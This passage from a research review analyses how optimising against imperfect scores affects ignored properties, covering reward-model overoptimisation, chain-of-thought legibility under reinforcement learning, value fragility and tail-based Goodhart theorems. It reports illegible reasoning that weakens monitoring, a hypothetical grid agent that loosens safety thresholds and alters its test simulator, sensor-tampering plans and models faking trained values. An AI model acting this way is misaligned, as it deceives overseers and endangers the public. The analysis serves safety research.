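The last three methods used preference models of the same type and size, but the average length of their responses differed by a factor of two. As in the earlier comparison, the effect on length depended on how training used the score. When Umer and colleagues rescaled all dimensions together instead of separately, GPRL's responses became about 30% longer and its win rate fell by roughly four points.

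GPRL doesn't test what happens to ignored properties, because all three dimensions enter the score. Umer and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't recover a quality the preference model doesn't represent. The monitor wouldn't detect a decline in such a quality either.

### Reasoning that only has to end in the right answer

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. In reinforcement learning on checkable answers, a program scores the final answer as right or wrong, and the readability of the reasoning doesn't affect the score. Readability here is a better test of the claim than length under a reward model.

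*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model that DeepSeek rewarded only for correct answers and for following a required format. Its accuracy on a set of competition maths problems rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its reasoning also became much longer, but length probably helped the score, since it gave the model more room to check its work and try other approaches.

The reasoning was also hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. The score seems to have ignored language, but the mixing alone doesn't show that training increased it. The base model had already trained on both languages and might have mixed them anyway. Measuring an increase would require the mixing rates on the same questions before and after training.

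For its next model, DeepSeek-R1, the company added a reward equal to the share of words in the intended language. If a question was in English and 900 of the 1,000 words of reasoning were in English, the reward was 0.9. This made the reasoning more readable. In DeepSeek's comparison, maths results stayed about the same with the reward, and coding results were slightly worse.

If language had no effect on the score, a perfect optimiser could produce the readable version without lowering the score. The slight loss could mean that mixing languages helped a little with coding, or it could be a side effect of training on two rewards at once.

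*Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026) reports how easy a model's reasoning was to follow before and after training, as rated by another language model on a 100-point scale. Training on correctness alone lowered the average rating by 2.1 points, while training the model to make its reasoning reflect how it reached its answers raised it by 1.5. The drop agrees in direction with the excess claim, but it is far too small to make the reasoning unreadable.

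### Does each training run drift its own way?

Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, studied how the effect depends on the task. They trained three small models on school maths problems, once by reinforcement learning on the final answer and once by supervised training to imitate worked solutions. They measured how easy the reasoning was to follow by how well other language models, shown part of it without the question, could guess the answer it was leading to.

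The table compares versions with similar accuracy. Negative numbers mean the reasoning from reinforcement learning was harder to follow than that from supervised training. In the last column, the readers were other models of the same type, trained in the same way.

| Model | Gap with outside readers | Gap with readers from parallel runs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | −0.28 | −0.15 |
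| Gemma, 1 billion parameters | −0.18 | −0.14 |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | 0.01 | 0.39 |

Qwen could already solve about 61% of the problems before training, and most of its improvement came from learning to stop after giving an answer. Llama and Gemma started at 8% and 3%, so they had to learn much more. Sullivan and Koller conclude that reasoning drifts away from ordinary language when a model has to discover new behaviour, but not when training only brings out what the model can already do.

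The last column helps test whether the score pushed the language in a particular direction. Llama and Gemma models had more trouble reading output from parallel runs after reinforcement learning than after supervised training. If some odd style helped the models get answers right, parallel runs should tend to find the same style, and the models should read one another's output easily. The difficulty fits a property the score ignores, which can change in a different direction in each run.

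But the comparison favours supervised training, because the supervised models all copied the same readable solutions. Supervised training may have made the reasoning clearer and the runs more alike, while reinforcement learning left the reasoning much as it was. The base models' own reasoning would be a better baseline for the excess claim. Results from three small models also can't show how much larger ones drift, although Sullivan and Koller reproduce an illegible fragment of GPT-5's reasoning from an evaluation by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems.

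They also prove that reinforcement learning on final answers permits unlimited drift, while supervised training limits it. The reinforcement learning result is like the box with 1,000 variables, where the score let the ignored variables take any value without pushing them toward any particular one.

Their final theorem is that any fixed limit on drift also limits the reward a model can reach. Their measure of drift covers the answer as well as the reasoning, so drift can grow even when the reasoning stays the same. Suppose people get a question right 90% of the time and a model writes exactly the reasoning they would. If the model errs once in 100 attempts, its answers alone give a drift of 0.14. If it errs once in a million, the drift is 1.06, and it grows without limit as errors become rarer. Sullivan and Koller argue that if the answers change while the reasoning stays the same, the meaning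 of the reasoning has changed. Even so, the theorem doesn't rule out a highly accurate model whose reasoning people can read.

### Models that stayed legible

Several large reasoning models produce text that is easy to follow. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) had an AI model rate the reasoning of five models on hard science, maths and puzzle questions. The scale ran from unintelligible to fully understandable in the user's language. All five averaged above 97%, and no piece of reasoning scored below 50%. DeepSeek-R1 still switched to Chinese occasionally.

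These ratings cover only questions that the models answered correctly, so they leave out reasoning that went badly wrong. DeepSeek-R1's training also rewarded keeping to one language, so it partly scored readability. The results show that strong performance doesn't require illegible reasoning, but not how much legibility each model lost or gained in training.

Readable reasoning may still leave out steps that a less capable reader needs. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) gave weaker models increasingly long portions of the reasoning of 12 open models and recorded how often the weaker models reached the right answer. The next table combines some of their results with the ratings from Emmons and colleagues. A dash means the study didn't include the model.

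| Model | Legibility rating | Accuracy in the 12-model study | Rank for usefulness to weaker models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.9% | – | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8% | – | – |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 99.7% | 81% | 11th |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.2% | 70% | 3rd |
| Qwen3 235B | 97.3% | – | – |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | – | 70% | 1st |
| OpenReasoning 32B | – | 58% | 2nd |
| Magistral Small | – | 62% | 12th |

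GPT-OSS 120B was the most accurate of the 12 models and had a near-perfect legibility rating, but its reasoning was almost the least useful to weaker models. A person checking only for strange language would have missed this. Across all 12, accuracy and usefulness had a correlation of −0.39, or −0.37 after controlling for length.

That correlation is weak evidence about the effects of training, because the models differ in size, data and method, and Roytburg and colleagues didn't compare any model with its earlier versions. Kimi K2 Thinking was among the most accurate models and ranked first for usefulness, so a model can be both accurate and useful.

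### Fewer different answers

Diversity is a property of a set of outputs, so no single response can be extreme on it. Rewards usually apply to one response at a time and don't measure diversity.

The vertex theorem applies to a model's average reward because it is a linear score, the sum of each possible response's reward times its probability. The probabilities can't be negative and must add up to 1, so at a vertex the model always gives the same response. If one response has the highest reward, the best policy is to always give it. If many tie for the highest reward, as when a checker accepts any correct program, every mixture of them is equally good.

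A penalty on KL divergence determines which of those mixtures is ideal. With a right-or-wrong reward, the ideal solution leaves the relative probabilities of correct responses unchanged. Suppose a model writes 1,000 different programs with equal probability and 100 of them are correct. With a weak penalty, it would end up writing those 100 almost exclusively, still with equal probability. Diversity would fall only because the model had almost stopped writing incorrect programs.

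Real training may not reach that solution. In *DeepSeek-R1*, the penalty for R1-Zero was small, and DeepSeek replaced the penalty's reference model with the latest version every 400 steps. Over 10,400 steps, small changes could add up, as they do when breeders select in rounds.

*The Best of N Worlds* (2025) measured the effect of reinforcement learning on a 7-billion-parameter model that writes code. Training pushed the entropy of the model's outputs, a measure of how spread out their probabilities are, towards zero. The model became more likely to solve a problem in one attempt, but in one comparison it became slightly less likely to solve it at least once in 128 attempts. This drop suggests that training removed some correct solutions along with the wrong ones. The paper proposes training on the highest score among several attempts, so that the score also rewards diversity.

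Image models seem to have the same problem. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth* (2026) cites studies in which reinforcement learning reduced the variety of a model's images.

Lower entropy should also bring a model's most probable text closer to its typical text. If a model gives the same response 90% of the time, that response is both the most probable and the most typical. After this kind of training, a model's most probable texts may therefore differ from the short and repetitive ones that Holtzman and colleagues found, though a fall in entropy is only indirect evidence of this.

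## When is an unusual value on an ignored dimension harmful?

A language model that mixes English and Chinese in its reasoning is atypical, but the mixing does harm only if someone needs to read the reasoning. In every earlier example, too, an option can be unusual without being bad. Whether an extreme is harmful depends on what people value and how those values combine, and the geometry of the options doesn't determine either.

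### One ruined attribute out of 100

Suppose people care about 100 attributes of a plan and rate each from 0 (ruined) to 1 (as good as it can be). Ruining one attribute of an otherwise perfect plan lowers the plan's value by 1% if that value is the sum of the ratings, but reduces it to 0 if the value is the lowest rating.

Values could also be multiplied together. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay on how hard it would be to reach a mostly great future, suggests treating the future's value as the product of many factors. The table compares the three rules, with the sum divided by 100 so that a perfect plan is worth 1 under each rule.

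| Ratings of the 100 attributes | Sum | Worst attribute | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at 0, the rest at 1 | 0.99 | 0 | 0 |
| One at 0.5, the rest at 1 | 0.995 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| All at 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.37 |
| All at 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.00003 |

Under the worst-attribute rule, one large failure is a disaster, but many small ones cost very little. Under the product rule, both are serious.

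Some goods clearly add up, such as the income from separate investments or the number of patients a clinic treats. Others are closer to the worst-attribute rule. A parachute with one torn strap isn't 99% as useful as an intact one, and extra food doesn't help someone who has no oxygen. LessWrong's *complexity of value* gives the example that dialling nine of a phone number's ten digits correctly doesn't connect you to someone 90% similar to your friend.

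Many goods add up within an ordinary range but follow the worst-attribute rule outside it. A passenger might accept a warmer cabin for a smoother ride, but no cabin temperature makes up for a crash. Dantzig could have accepted a little more salt for a tastier dinner, but no taste would have made up for 400 grams of salt. For goods like these, a shift of one standard deviation usually does little harm, while a value at the limit can ruin the whole outcome. The limit claim would therefore justify much more alarm than the excess claim.

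An extreme value on an ignored attribute can also be good. If a plan's overall value is the sum of its attributes and selection moves an ignored attribute in a random direction, the plan gains about as often as it loses. If the plan is instead judged by its worst attribute, a gain on one attribute can't make up for a loss on another.

### How many dimensions matter?

Suppose a trip to the airport is a disaster if any of its critical features is more than three standard deviations worse than average. If the features are normal and independent, 0.4% of unselected trips are disasters when there are three critical features, 13% when there are 100, and 74% when there are 1,000. The total number of features doesn't affect these figures.

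Most ordinary trips go well. So either few features are critical, or they become dangerous only far outside the range that ordinary trips cover.

Selection can make a disaster much more likely even with few critical features. If there are three, each with a correlation of −0.3 with speed and each worse at lower values, the fastest of a million trips has about a 15% chance of being a disaster. Adding a million irrelevant features, such as the colours of the cars along the way, doesn't change that chance.

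Adding dimensions can even reduce the shift in the critical ones. Suppose the score gives random weights to D independent features. For the best of a million options, the squared shifts add up to about 24 whatever D is, and three critical features account for 3/D of that on average. Their combined shift is typically about 0.27 standard deviations with 1,000 features and 0.008 with a million.

Real scores don't have random weights, though. A fast trip involves hard braking for physical reasons, no matter how many other features we record. The danger depends on how many features are critical and how strongly the score is related to them, and we can learn little about either from the total number of features.

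### Leaving out one part of human values

Yudkowsky argued in *Value is Fragile* (2009) that a future not shaped by goals inherited in detail from human morality would contain almost nothing valuable. His examples leave out one component of human values and keep nearly everything else. A mind without boredom might replay a single excellent experience forever. A mind that cared about feelings but not what they were about might feel that it had made a discovery or helped a friend, without doing either. A mind that didn't value conscious experience might make real discoveries that nobody was there to enjoy, though Yudkowsky admits he doesn't know whether this is possible.

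He claims only that more than one component is critical, not that all of them are. In *In Praise of Boredom*, he picks sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the three most important human qualities, and says that losing any one would eliminate most of the future's expected value. He adds that humans might even want to be friends with an alien species that had evolved just these three. He calls making such a list a fool's errand because human nature is so complicated, but his remark about aliens suggests that fairly few dimensions could be critical.

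In the boredom example, leaving out boredom is harmful because a maximiser without it has no reason to vary what it does. Boredom is a form of diminishing returns. Suppose someone has 100 hours to divide among 100 equally good experiences, and h hours of any one are worth √h to them. Spending an hour on each gives a total of 100. A machine that has learned everything except boredom gives all 100 hours to whichever experience it rates even slightly above the others. That result is worth only 10 to the person, 90% less than an even split.

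Yudkowsky argues that most possible maximisers would explore only as much as they needed to find good options, and then repeat the best one. So he doesn't expect an intelligent machine to develop boredom just because exploring is useful. He thinks humans want novelty for its own sake because of our particular evolution.

### Small errors in learned values

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), a list of gaps in the argument that AI threatens human survival, Katja Grace objects that these examples set a component to zero, so they don't show what happens if a machine learns every component slightly wrong. Human faces are fragile in the same sense, she writes, because a face without a nose doesn't look like a typical face. But programs that learn to generate faces from photographs almost never leave out the nose. A child drawing a face from memory might leave it out, and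 a person writing down human values from memory might similarly forget boredom.

Grace also argues that human values are a region rather than a single point. People would probably still disagree with one another after long reflection, so having a machine in charge whose values differ slightly from yours may be no worse for you than having another person in charge.

The example with 100 hours supports her distinction. Suppose a machine has learned boredom correctly but overrates half of the experiences by 10% and underrates the other half by 10%. It spends about 1.2 hours on each experience it overrates and 0.8 on each of the others, and the person loses only 0.5% of the possible value. If the machine also underestimates boredom, treating h hours as worth h^0.9, the loss is about 9%, still far below the 90% loss when it ignores boredom entirely.

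A general bound also supports her view. If the learned value of every option is within ε of its true value, the option with the highest learned value is at most 2ε worse than the best one, because the learned value can be at most ε too high for the chosen option and at most ε too low for the best one. This holds in any number of dimensions, however strong the search is.

The best answer to Grace is that the errors may be small for most options and very large for a few. Suppose a machine's learned values are perfect except for one option in a million, which is worthless but gets the highest rating. A test on 1,000 random options would miss the problem 99.9% of the time. A machine that picks the highest-rated of 100 random options would choose a worthless one at most once in 10,000 selections, but a machine that finds the highest-rated option overall would choose a worthless one every time.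 Such an error could easily arise if people can't tell a good result from a faked one, because they might give their highest rating to a plan that tampers with the sensors so that everything looks fine.

The face generators produce pictures that resemble their training data rather than search for the picture that a face detector rates highest, so they don't test for this kind of error. The winner of that search might not look like a face at all, because directed changes easily fool image classifiers. Grace's side can answer that nobody has to search that way, because a system could generate plans the way current programs generate faces.

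So the disagreement is partly about how future systems will choose. Grace's analogy is strong for a system that produces plans like the good ones it has seen, but weak for one that searches for the plan with the highest learned value. People who want results better than any existing example have a reason to build the second kind. Grace also accepts that a system might only pretend to have the values its training aimed for, in which case its real values could be almost anything.

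Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) gives another reason for hope. Very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, but aircraft are common because engineers aimed for those few. In the same way, good futures could be rare among possible futures but still likely if people aim for them. But engineers learned from prototypes that crashed, so the comparison works best for mistakes people can survive and correct.

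### How much does a safe goal have to specify?

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy show that pursuing a fixed goal about outcomes leads to catastrophe once an agent is capable enough, but their result depends on a specific definition of catastrophe. They rate outcomes from −1 to 1 and compare an agent with two baselines. The first, which they call the contemporary value, is the best average result from an agent that acts without any information about the world or what people want. For example, a robot controlled by an untrained neural network would probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but mostly harmless.

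The second baseline, the primordial value, is the best average result from a highly capable agent whose goal contains no information about what people want. Such an agent might rearrange the world into something unrecognisable. In the cases that concern Marklund and colleagues, this value is close to zero and the contemporary value is well above it. They call performance catastrophic if its average falls below a threshold between the two, so a catastrophe in their sense doesn't have to be the worst possible outcome.

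Their first theorem gives the least information about people's preferences that a goal must contain if a fully capable agent is to avoid catastrophe:

I ≥ (1/p) · D(V ‖ b)

Here I is the information in bits, V is the threshold, and b is the primordial value plus half its standard deviation. D is the KL divergence, also in bits, between a coin that lands heads with probability V and one that lands heads with probability b. Each outcome has an average chance that a capable agent could bring it about, taken over the environments the agent might face, and p is the highest of these averages.

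For example, if V is 0.5, b is 0.001 and p is one in a million, then D is about 4 bits, and the goal must contain at least 4 million bits, or half a megabyte. To see why p matters, suppose that outcomes fall into a million groups and the agent will be able to reach only one of them, but the designers don't know which. For the agent to do well half the time, the goal has to rank a good outcome first in about half of the groups, which takes about 4 bits per group on average.

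Marklund and colleagues expect real goals to need far more than half a megabyte. In their example of an agent that writes and runs software, an outcome is a full record of future requests, data and test results. Specifying one record might take terabytes, and the agent might need millions or billions of alternatives in case the first choices couldn't be achieved.

The theorem doesn't show that these estimates are right. With V at 0.5, D reaches a trillion bits only if b is about as small as the chance of two trillion heads in a row. b could be that small if nearly all conceivable records are worthless noise, but that claim about the world would need separate support.

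### What replaces the corner?

Apart from the threshold, this theorem mainly requires that the values of different outcomes be independent draws from the same distribution, and that what people want be independent of which results the agent can attain. It does not involve axes, corners or a shared budget.

This argument depends on independence between outcomes, as the corner argument depended on a linear score and flat sides. Independence means that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other. Where the goal contains no information, the agent's favourite outcome is therefore a random draw, with no tendency towards a limit. Marklund and colleagues get from atypical to probably bad mostly by assuming that most attainable outcomes are bad when a capable agent optimises for something unrelated to human preferences.

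Their second theorem lets the agent generalise by assuming that outcomes fall into known groups. All outcomes in a group have the same value, and the values of different groups are still independent. The formula stays the same, but p is now the chance of reaching a group. Marklund and colleagues argue that p could still be tiny if similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together.

That is less convincing when people care about broad groups. An electricity company may care mainly about whether the grid stays up, and a capable agent could probably keep it up in almost any environment. With p close to 1, the minimum in the example falls to about 4 bits. The theorem would then no longer show that a safe goal is hard to specify, although 4 bits might not be enough.

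In Marklund and colleagues' own example of a catastrophe, the score is coupled to something it ignores. A software agent manages an electricity grid, and its goal rewards fewer outages and passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. Loosening the thresholds reduces the number of outages but raises the risk of a large blackout. That risk is much like the omitted attributes in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, and it would rise even if people's values generalised well from one outcome to another.

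The third theorem, which Marklund and colleagues call Goldilocks' Law, covers an agent with limited capabilities. The agent starts with the policies that do best without any information, and optimisation pressure makes it favour those that score higher on the goal. If some of these policies are truly better than others, optimising at some level of pressure can improve on the contemporary value, even when the goal contains very little information.

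The proof uses a goal equal to η times the true value plus random noise, where η is small. When the pressure is close to zero, the true value rises at a rate of η times its average variance among the starting policies. If η is 0.1 and the variance is 0.04, each unit of pressure adds only about 0.004 at first, on a scale from −1 to 1. The theorem therefore guarantees some improvement but not a large one, although Marklund and colleagues call the results of suitable limits valuable.

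### Does capping one dimension move the extreme to another?

Designers who know about a dangerous dimension can add it to the score or cap it. For goods that follow the worst-attribute rule, a cap is usually safer. Suppose a car's score is the number of minutes it saves minus 100 for each passenger killed. Saving 101 minutes then raises the score even if a passenger dies. A larger penalty only increases the number of minutes needed to outweigh a death, whereas a rule that excludes every trip expected to kill a passenger doesn't allow the trade.

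Both methods require someone to name the dimension, and a cap also requires a safe limit. Marklund and colleagues accept that designers can typically patch a goal to rule out any failure they have identified, but argue that there are too many possible failures to list in advance.

If the dimensions share a budget, capping one moves the extreme to the next most productive one, as Dantzig found with his diet. This doesn't happen when each dimension has its own separate range.

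In best-of-n selection, capping one feature that affects the score makes the winner more extreme on the others. Suppose the score depends equally on two independent side effects. In the best of a million options, each shifts by 3.4 standard deviations. If the designers cap one by holding it at its average and draw another million options, the other shifts by 4.9. With 24 side effects, capping one raises the shift in each of the others only from 0.99 to 1.01. The squared shifts add up to the same total in every case. The increase in the other shifts may still be harmless if it is spread over many features or affects only ones that nobody cares about.

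When a machine truly maximizes its score, repeatedly capping its methods can lead it to dangers nobody has listed. Suppose it can raise its score in 100 ways, three of which are dangerous, but nobody knows which three. It pushes the most productive one to the limit. If danger is unrelated to productivity, there is a 3% chance that this one is dangerous. Each time the designers cap one, the machine moves on to the next. After ten caps it has pushed 11 to the limit, and the chance that at least one of them was dangerous is 30%. Dantzig could safely find problems this way because he tasted the bouillon before adopting the diet.

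The designers could instead cap every feature they measure, including those that don't seem dangerous. With 1,000 independent normal features, a rule that rejects any option with a feature more than five standard deviations from average would exclude only about one unselected option in 1,700. It would also stop a search from pushing any of those features to a distant limit. The rule might exclude some excellent options, but that would matter little if ordinary options were good enough.

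A rule like this can still miss an extreme combination. In the cube with a million coordinates, the average became extreme, but every coordinate would have passed the check.

Limits on the search itself, such as a quantilizer's, also cover dimensions that nobody has listed. Marklund and colleagues suggest another approach, in which the agent keeps learning what people want after it starts work. Designers could watch the agent and correct it, and it could ask them about outcomes it was unsure of. Marklund and colleagues leave open when this would prevent a catastrophe.

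## Does the argument hold when no distribution has heavy tails?

A rival account of why selection goes wrong makes no use of corners or budgets. It treats the score as the sum of what people want and a mistake:

score = goal + error

A trip's score might be its true worth to the passenger plus the rating's error. A high score then comes from high true worth, high error or both, and the tails of the two distributions largely determine the mix. If selection could fail only in this way, light-tailed errors would be little cause for worry, and the geometric argument would add nothing.

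### Where a high score comes from

Suppose the goal is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and the error is independent of it. An option with a goal of 1 needs an error of 5 to score 6, while an option with a goal of 0 needs an error of 6. The table shows how much more often the better option reaches a given score.

| Error | Advantage at a score of 6 | Advantage at a score of 100 | Average goal as selection gets stronger |
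|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 290 times | About 10⁴³ times | Rises towards 1 |
| Exponential, average 1 | 2.7 times | 2.7 times | Rises to 0.58 and stays there |
| Chance of exceeding x is 1/x⁴ | 2.1 times | 1.04 times | Rises, then falls back to 0.5 |

With a normal error, an error of 6 is so much rarer than an error of 5 that high scores mostly come from good options. With the exponential error, each extra unit makes an error rarer by the same factor, so beyond a certain point more selection makes no difference. In the last row, an error of 100 is almost as common as an error of 99, so the goal hardly affects which options score highest.

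*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves the results in the last two rows. It calls Goodhart's law weak when further selection is useless and strong when further selection does harm. In the power-law case, the harm is that the average goal rises at first and then falls back to where it was before selection. The paper also warns that when errors have thick tails, keeping fewer than the top 14% of options can be counterproductive even if score and goal have a correlation of 0.99. With normal errors, the goal keeps rising as selection gets stricter.

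Kwa and colleagues prove more general versions for independent errors. If the error's tail falls off faster than any exponential and the goal has no upper limit, the average goal rises without limit as the required score rises. If the error has a heavy tail (strictly, a slightly stronger condition) and the goal has a finite average and a sufficiently lighter tail, the average goal approaches its value without selection. When the goal and the error both have power-law tails, El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that the score remains an excellent guide to the goal if the goal's tail is heavy enough compared with the error's.

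If goal and error are both normal, the goal's share of the winner's advantage is the same however many options there are. Suppose each has a standard deviation of 1. The best of a million options then scores about 6.9, of which 3.4 comes from the goal and the rest from the error. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) uses this model to argue that stronger optimisation doesn't help because the error's contribution grows without bound, but the goal's contribution also grows without bound, in the same proportion.

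### When the error depends on the goal

Independence between the error and the goal is a poor assumption when the score leaves out part of the goal. Suppose passengers want speed minus harm, and the score is speed alone. The error is the score minus the goal, which here is the harm. Harm also enters the goal with the opposite sign, so the error and the goal will usually be related.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the independence assumption in two cases. In one, goal and error are jointly normal and the goal varies more than the error. The average goal then rises in proportion to the required score, whatever the correlation between goal and error. Among the top options, the correlation between score and goal shrinks towards zero, but the average goal keeps rising, so Majka and El-Mhamdi call this case benign.

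Their formula matches the rule for correlated features in best-of-n selection, with the goal as the feature. It also shows why the condition on the variances matters. Suppose speed and harm each have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.5, and passengers give harm three times the weight of speed. The goal then has a variance of 7 and the error a variance of 9, so the condition fails. Each standard deviation of extra speed adds 1 to the goal, but the harm that comes with it subtracts 1.5. Selecting harder for speed therefore makes passengers worse off without limit, even though every distribution is normal.

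A developer could predict this from unselected trips, where speed and the passengers' goal already have a correlation of −0.19. When two quantities are jointly normal, the average of one changes with the other at the same rate everywhere, so a score that works on ordinary options also works on the best ones.

For that to happen with light tails, the relation between score and goal has to change at high scores. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the goal is standard normal. The error is normal with a standard deviation of 2 if the goal is between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise, so it averages zero at every level of the goal. An option can reach a score of 6 with a goal of 6, but over a million times as many options reach it with an ordinary goal and a large error. Kwa and colleagues state that the average goal approaches 0 as selection gets stronger. I calculate that it would approach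 1 instead, because among options with a goal between −1 and 1, those near 1 need the least error to reach a high score.

 Either way, the strongest selection gains at most one standard deviation.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton had earlier found that true quality eventually fell as they optimised against small reward models. Kwa and colleagues suspect that dependence explains this too, because the reward models they tested themselves seemed to have light tails, and with light tails and independent errors true quality should have kept rising. They accept other explanations, such as heavier tails in the models Gao and colleagues used.

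Dependence between the error and the goal is most harmful when tails are heavy. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case where the error has the same average and variance at every level of the goal, but its tail is thicker for worse options. The very highest scores then come from terrible options, and the average goal value of the selected options falls without limit as selection gets stronger.

In Majka and El-Mhamdi's other case, the goal can't go below zero, the error has a heavy tail, and large errors occur mostly when the goal is near zero. Selection drives the average goal to zero. At a given required score, the average is lower when the error's tail is lighter, because fewer options reach that score. But once selection is strong enough, keeping one option in n leaves an average goal of about 1/n, whichever of these tails the error has. The result here therefore depends on the link between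 goal and error, and the thickness of the tail only determines which required score keeps a given share of options.

### Corners without tails

In the geometric argument, the boundary of the feasible set changes the relation between score and goal. The car in the earlier example served its passengers better only until its route was as direct as possible. Karwowski and colleagues drew the random rewards in their experiments from uniform distributions between fixed limits, which have no tails. The true reward still rose and then fell in about a fifth of the experiments.

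We can also remove the score's tail. Suppose plans have positive scores s, and the designers replace each score with s/(1 + s), which never reaches 1. The ranking of the plans doesn't change, so the best of n plans and the best plan overall stay the same. (If plans have uncertain results, their order by average score can change.) Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem doesn't depend on tails either.

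When a budget is split at random among 100 attributes, the chance that one attribute gets more than a share x is (1 − x)⁹⁹, which falls off faster than e^(−99x). A directed search that scores only that attribute still takes the other 99 to zero. Someone who prefers the tail-based account could reply that a bounded quantity can behave as if it had a heavy tail, as Kwa and colleagues point out for language models, whose possible outputs are finite in number. That reply doesn't apply here because the chance of a large share falls off so quickly.

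### Removing one premise at a time

The limit claim can therefore be true when every tail is light, but only if the score is coupled to the ignored dimensions and the search gets near the optimum. For the result to be harmful, the ignored dimensions must also matter to someone. The budget with 100 attributes shows what happens when each of these conditions is missing.

Giving each attribute its own separate allowance removes the coupling. Moving the ignored attributes then can't improve the score, though some software would still return them at a limit. The argument also requires a coupling that pushes the ignored attributes toward their extremes, and a shared limit on the sum of squares pushes them to the middle of their range.

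If the coupling stays but the search only picks the best of a million random splits, each ignored attribute falls from 1% of the budget to about 0.88%. This drop supports the excess claim, but the attributes are still far from zero.

Suppose the search is directed, the shared budget is a factory's floor space, and the 99 ignored attributes are products that nobody buys. The search removes all 99, so the limit claim still holds, but the owner is better off.

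### Search, coupling and tails together

To compare light and heavy tails when the score and the ignored dimension are coupled, suppose each option transfers money from one account to another. The score is the receiving account's balance, and the ignored dimension is the paying account's balance, which can go into debt up to a credit limit. In the heavy-tailed version, the chance that a transfer exceeds x is 1/x³. Falls in the paying account's balance are measured in standard deviations of the transfers.

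| Search | Coupling | Light tails | Heavy tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | None | The ignored dimension is as it was before selection, because the score carries no information about it | The same. Very extreme values are more common, but no more so than among unselected options |
| Best-of-n | Shared budget | The paying account falls by about 4.9 for the best of a million, because much larger transfers are too rare to turn up | It falls by about 155, or to the credit limit if that comes first, because huge transfers do turn up |
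| Directed | None | The ignored dimension ends wherever the search method leaves it, because no value of it raises the score | The same, because the search doesn't wait for rare draws |
| Directed | Shared budget | The paying account goes to the credit limit, because every further unit raises the score | The same, although the limit may be much further away |

Tails matter most for best-of-n selection with a shared budget. They have little effect on a directed search because it builds its options instead of sampling them. The last row assumes that nothing stops the search before it reaches the limit.

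### Where tails still matter

Developers often try to stop a directed search early by penalising the KL divergence from its starting point. Kwa and colleagues prove that if a quantity has a light tail, a small divergence allows only a small change in its average. If the tail is heavy, the average can rise by any amount while the divergence stays arbitrarily close to zero.

For example, when transfers have the 1/x³ tail, a transfer above 10,000 has a probability of one in a trillion. Suppose training raises that to one in 1,000 without changing the relative probabilities of smaller transfers. The average transfer rises by about 15, or 17 standard deviations, but the KL divergence is only 0.02, about a tenth of the divergence from picking the better of two random options. For a normally distributed quantity, the same divergence would allow a shift of at most 0.2 standard deviations. Because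 of the np limit, best-of-n selection would need about a billion draws to make such large transfers this common. So with heavy tails, a limit on n gives much better protection than a limit on KL divergence.

Kwa and colleagues looked for this problem in an open reward model by running a directed search for text with a very high reward. The best text they found was so improbable that a language model writing it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 from its starting point, which is more than picking the best of a million responses would produce. The model's average reward would rise by less than 0.03, too little to offset a KL penalty. But the search covered only a tiny part of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible texts, so it can't rule out a better one.

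El-Mhamdi and Hoang point out that if the score has a modest range but the goal can fall very far, the error gets its thick upper tail from the goal's lower end. The shape of the tail may then depend less on which score people choose than on how bad outcomes can get. They call this speculative because goal and error are probably not independent here. The idea fits Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result that the possible damage depends on the lower bounds of the omitted attributes.

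Capping the score removes its heavy tail but can also remove the incentive to avoid the worst outcomes. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent. If its reward stops changing beyond a certain profit or loss, it has no reason to avoid a ruinous loss more than a merely large one.

### Does this answer the objection from limited search?

Turner objected that real machines can't compare every possible plan, and that if errors have light tails, the plans they do compare are unlikely to include a disastrous mistake.

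The geometric argument has a good defense even with light tails. Such tails make extreme options rare, but rarity protects people only from a search that draws options at random. In the cube with 1,000 coordinates, the scores have a tail at least as light as a normal distribution's, and the best corner scores 55 standard deviations above the average. No feasible number of random draws would come close to that score, but a directed search reached it in 1,000 steps. Linear programming software and reinforcement learning also use directed search.

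A defender of the objection can answer that the cube was an easy case, because its score was a plain sum, and that a directed search can get stuck on harder problems. Developers can also limit the search. Marklund and colleagues interpret both early stopping and staying close to a base policy as limits on what an agent learns about its environment, and their Goldilocks' Law gives a reason to want such limits. On this view, the geometry describes where an unlimited search would end, and the dispute continues, but over how strong the search is instead of how heavy the tails are.

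The defender is right that the dispute has changed, but the objection is now weaker, because light tails alone don't justify Thomas and Kwa's "full speed ahead", which assumed independent errors. Someone who thinks a system is safe has to argue that its score isn't coupled to anything important, or that its search will stop well short of the limits.

Those claims are also easier to check than the thickness of a tail. Kwa and colleagues examined 30,000 random texts and 16,000 texts from a language model, but samples that small can reveal little about an error that occurs once in a trillion texts. Developers know whether their training method follows the slope of the score, and they can track named attributes during training, though they can still miss unnamed ones.

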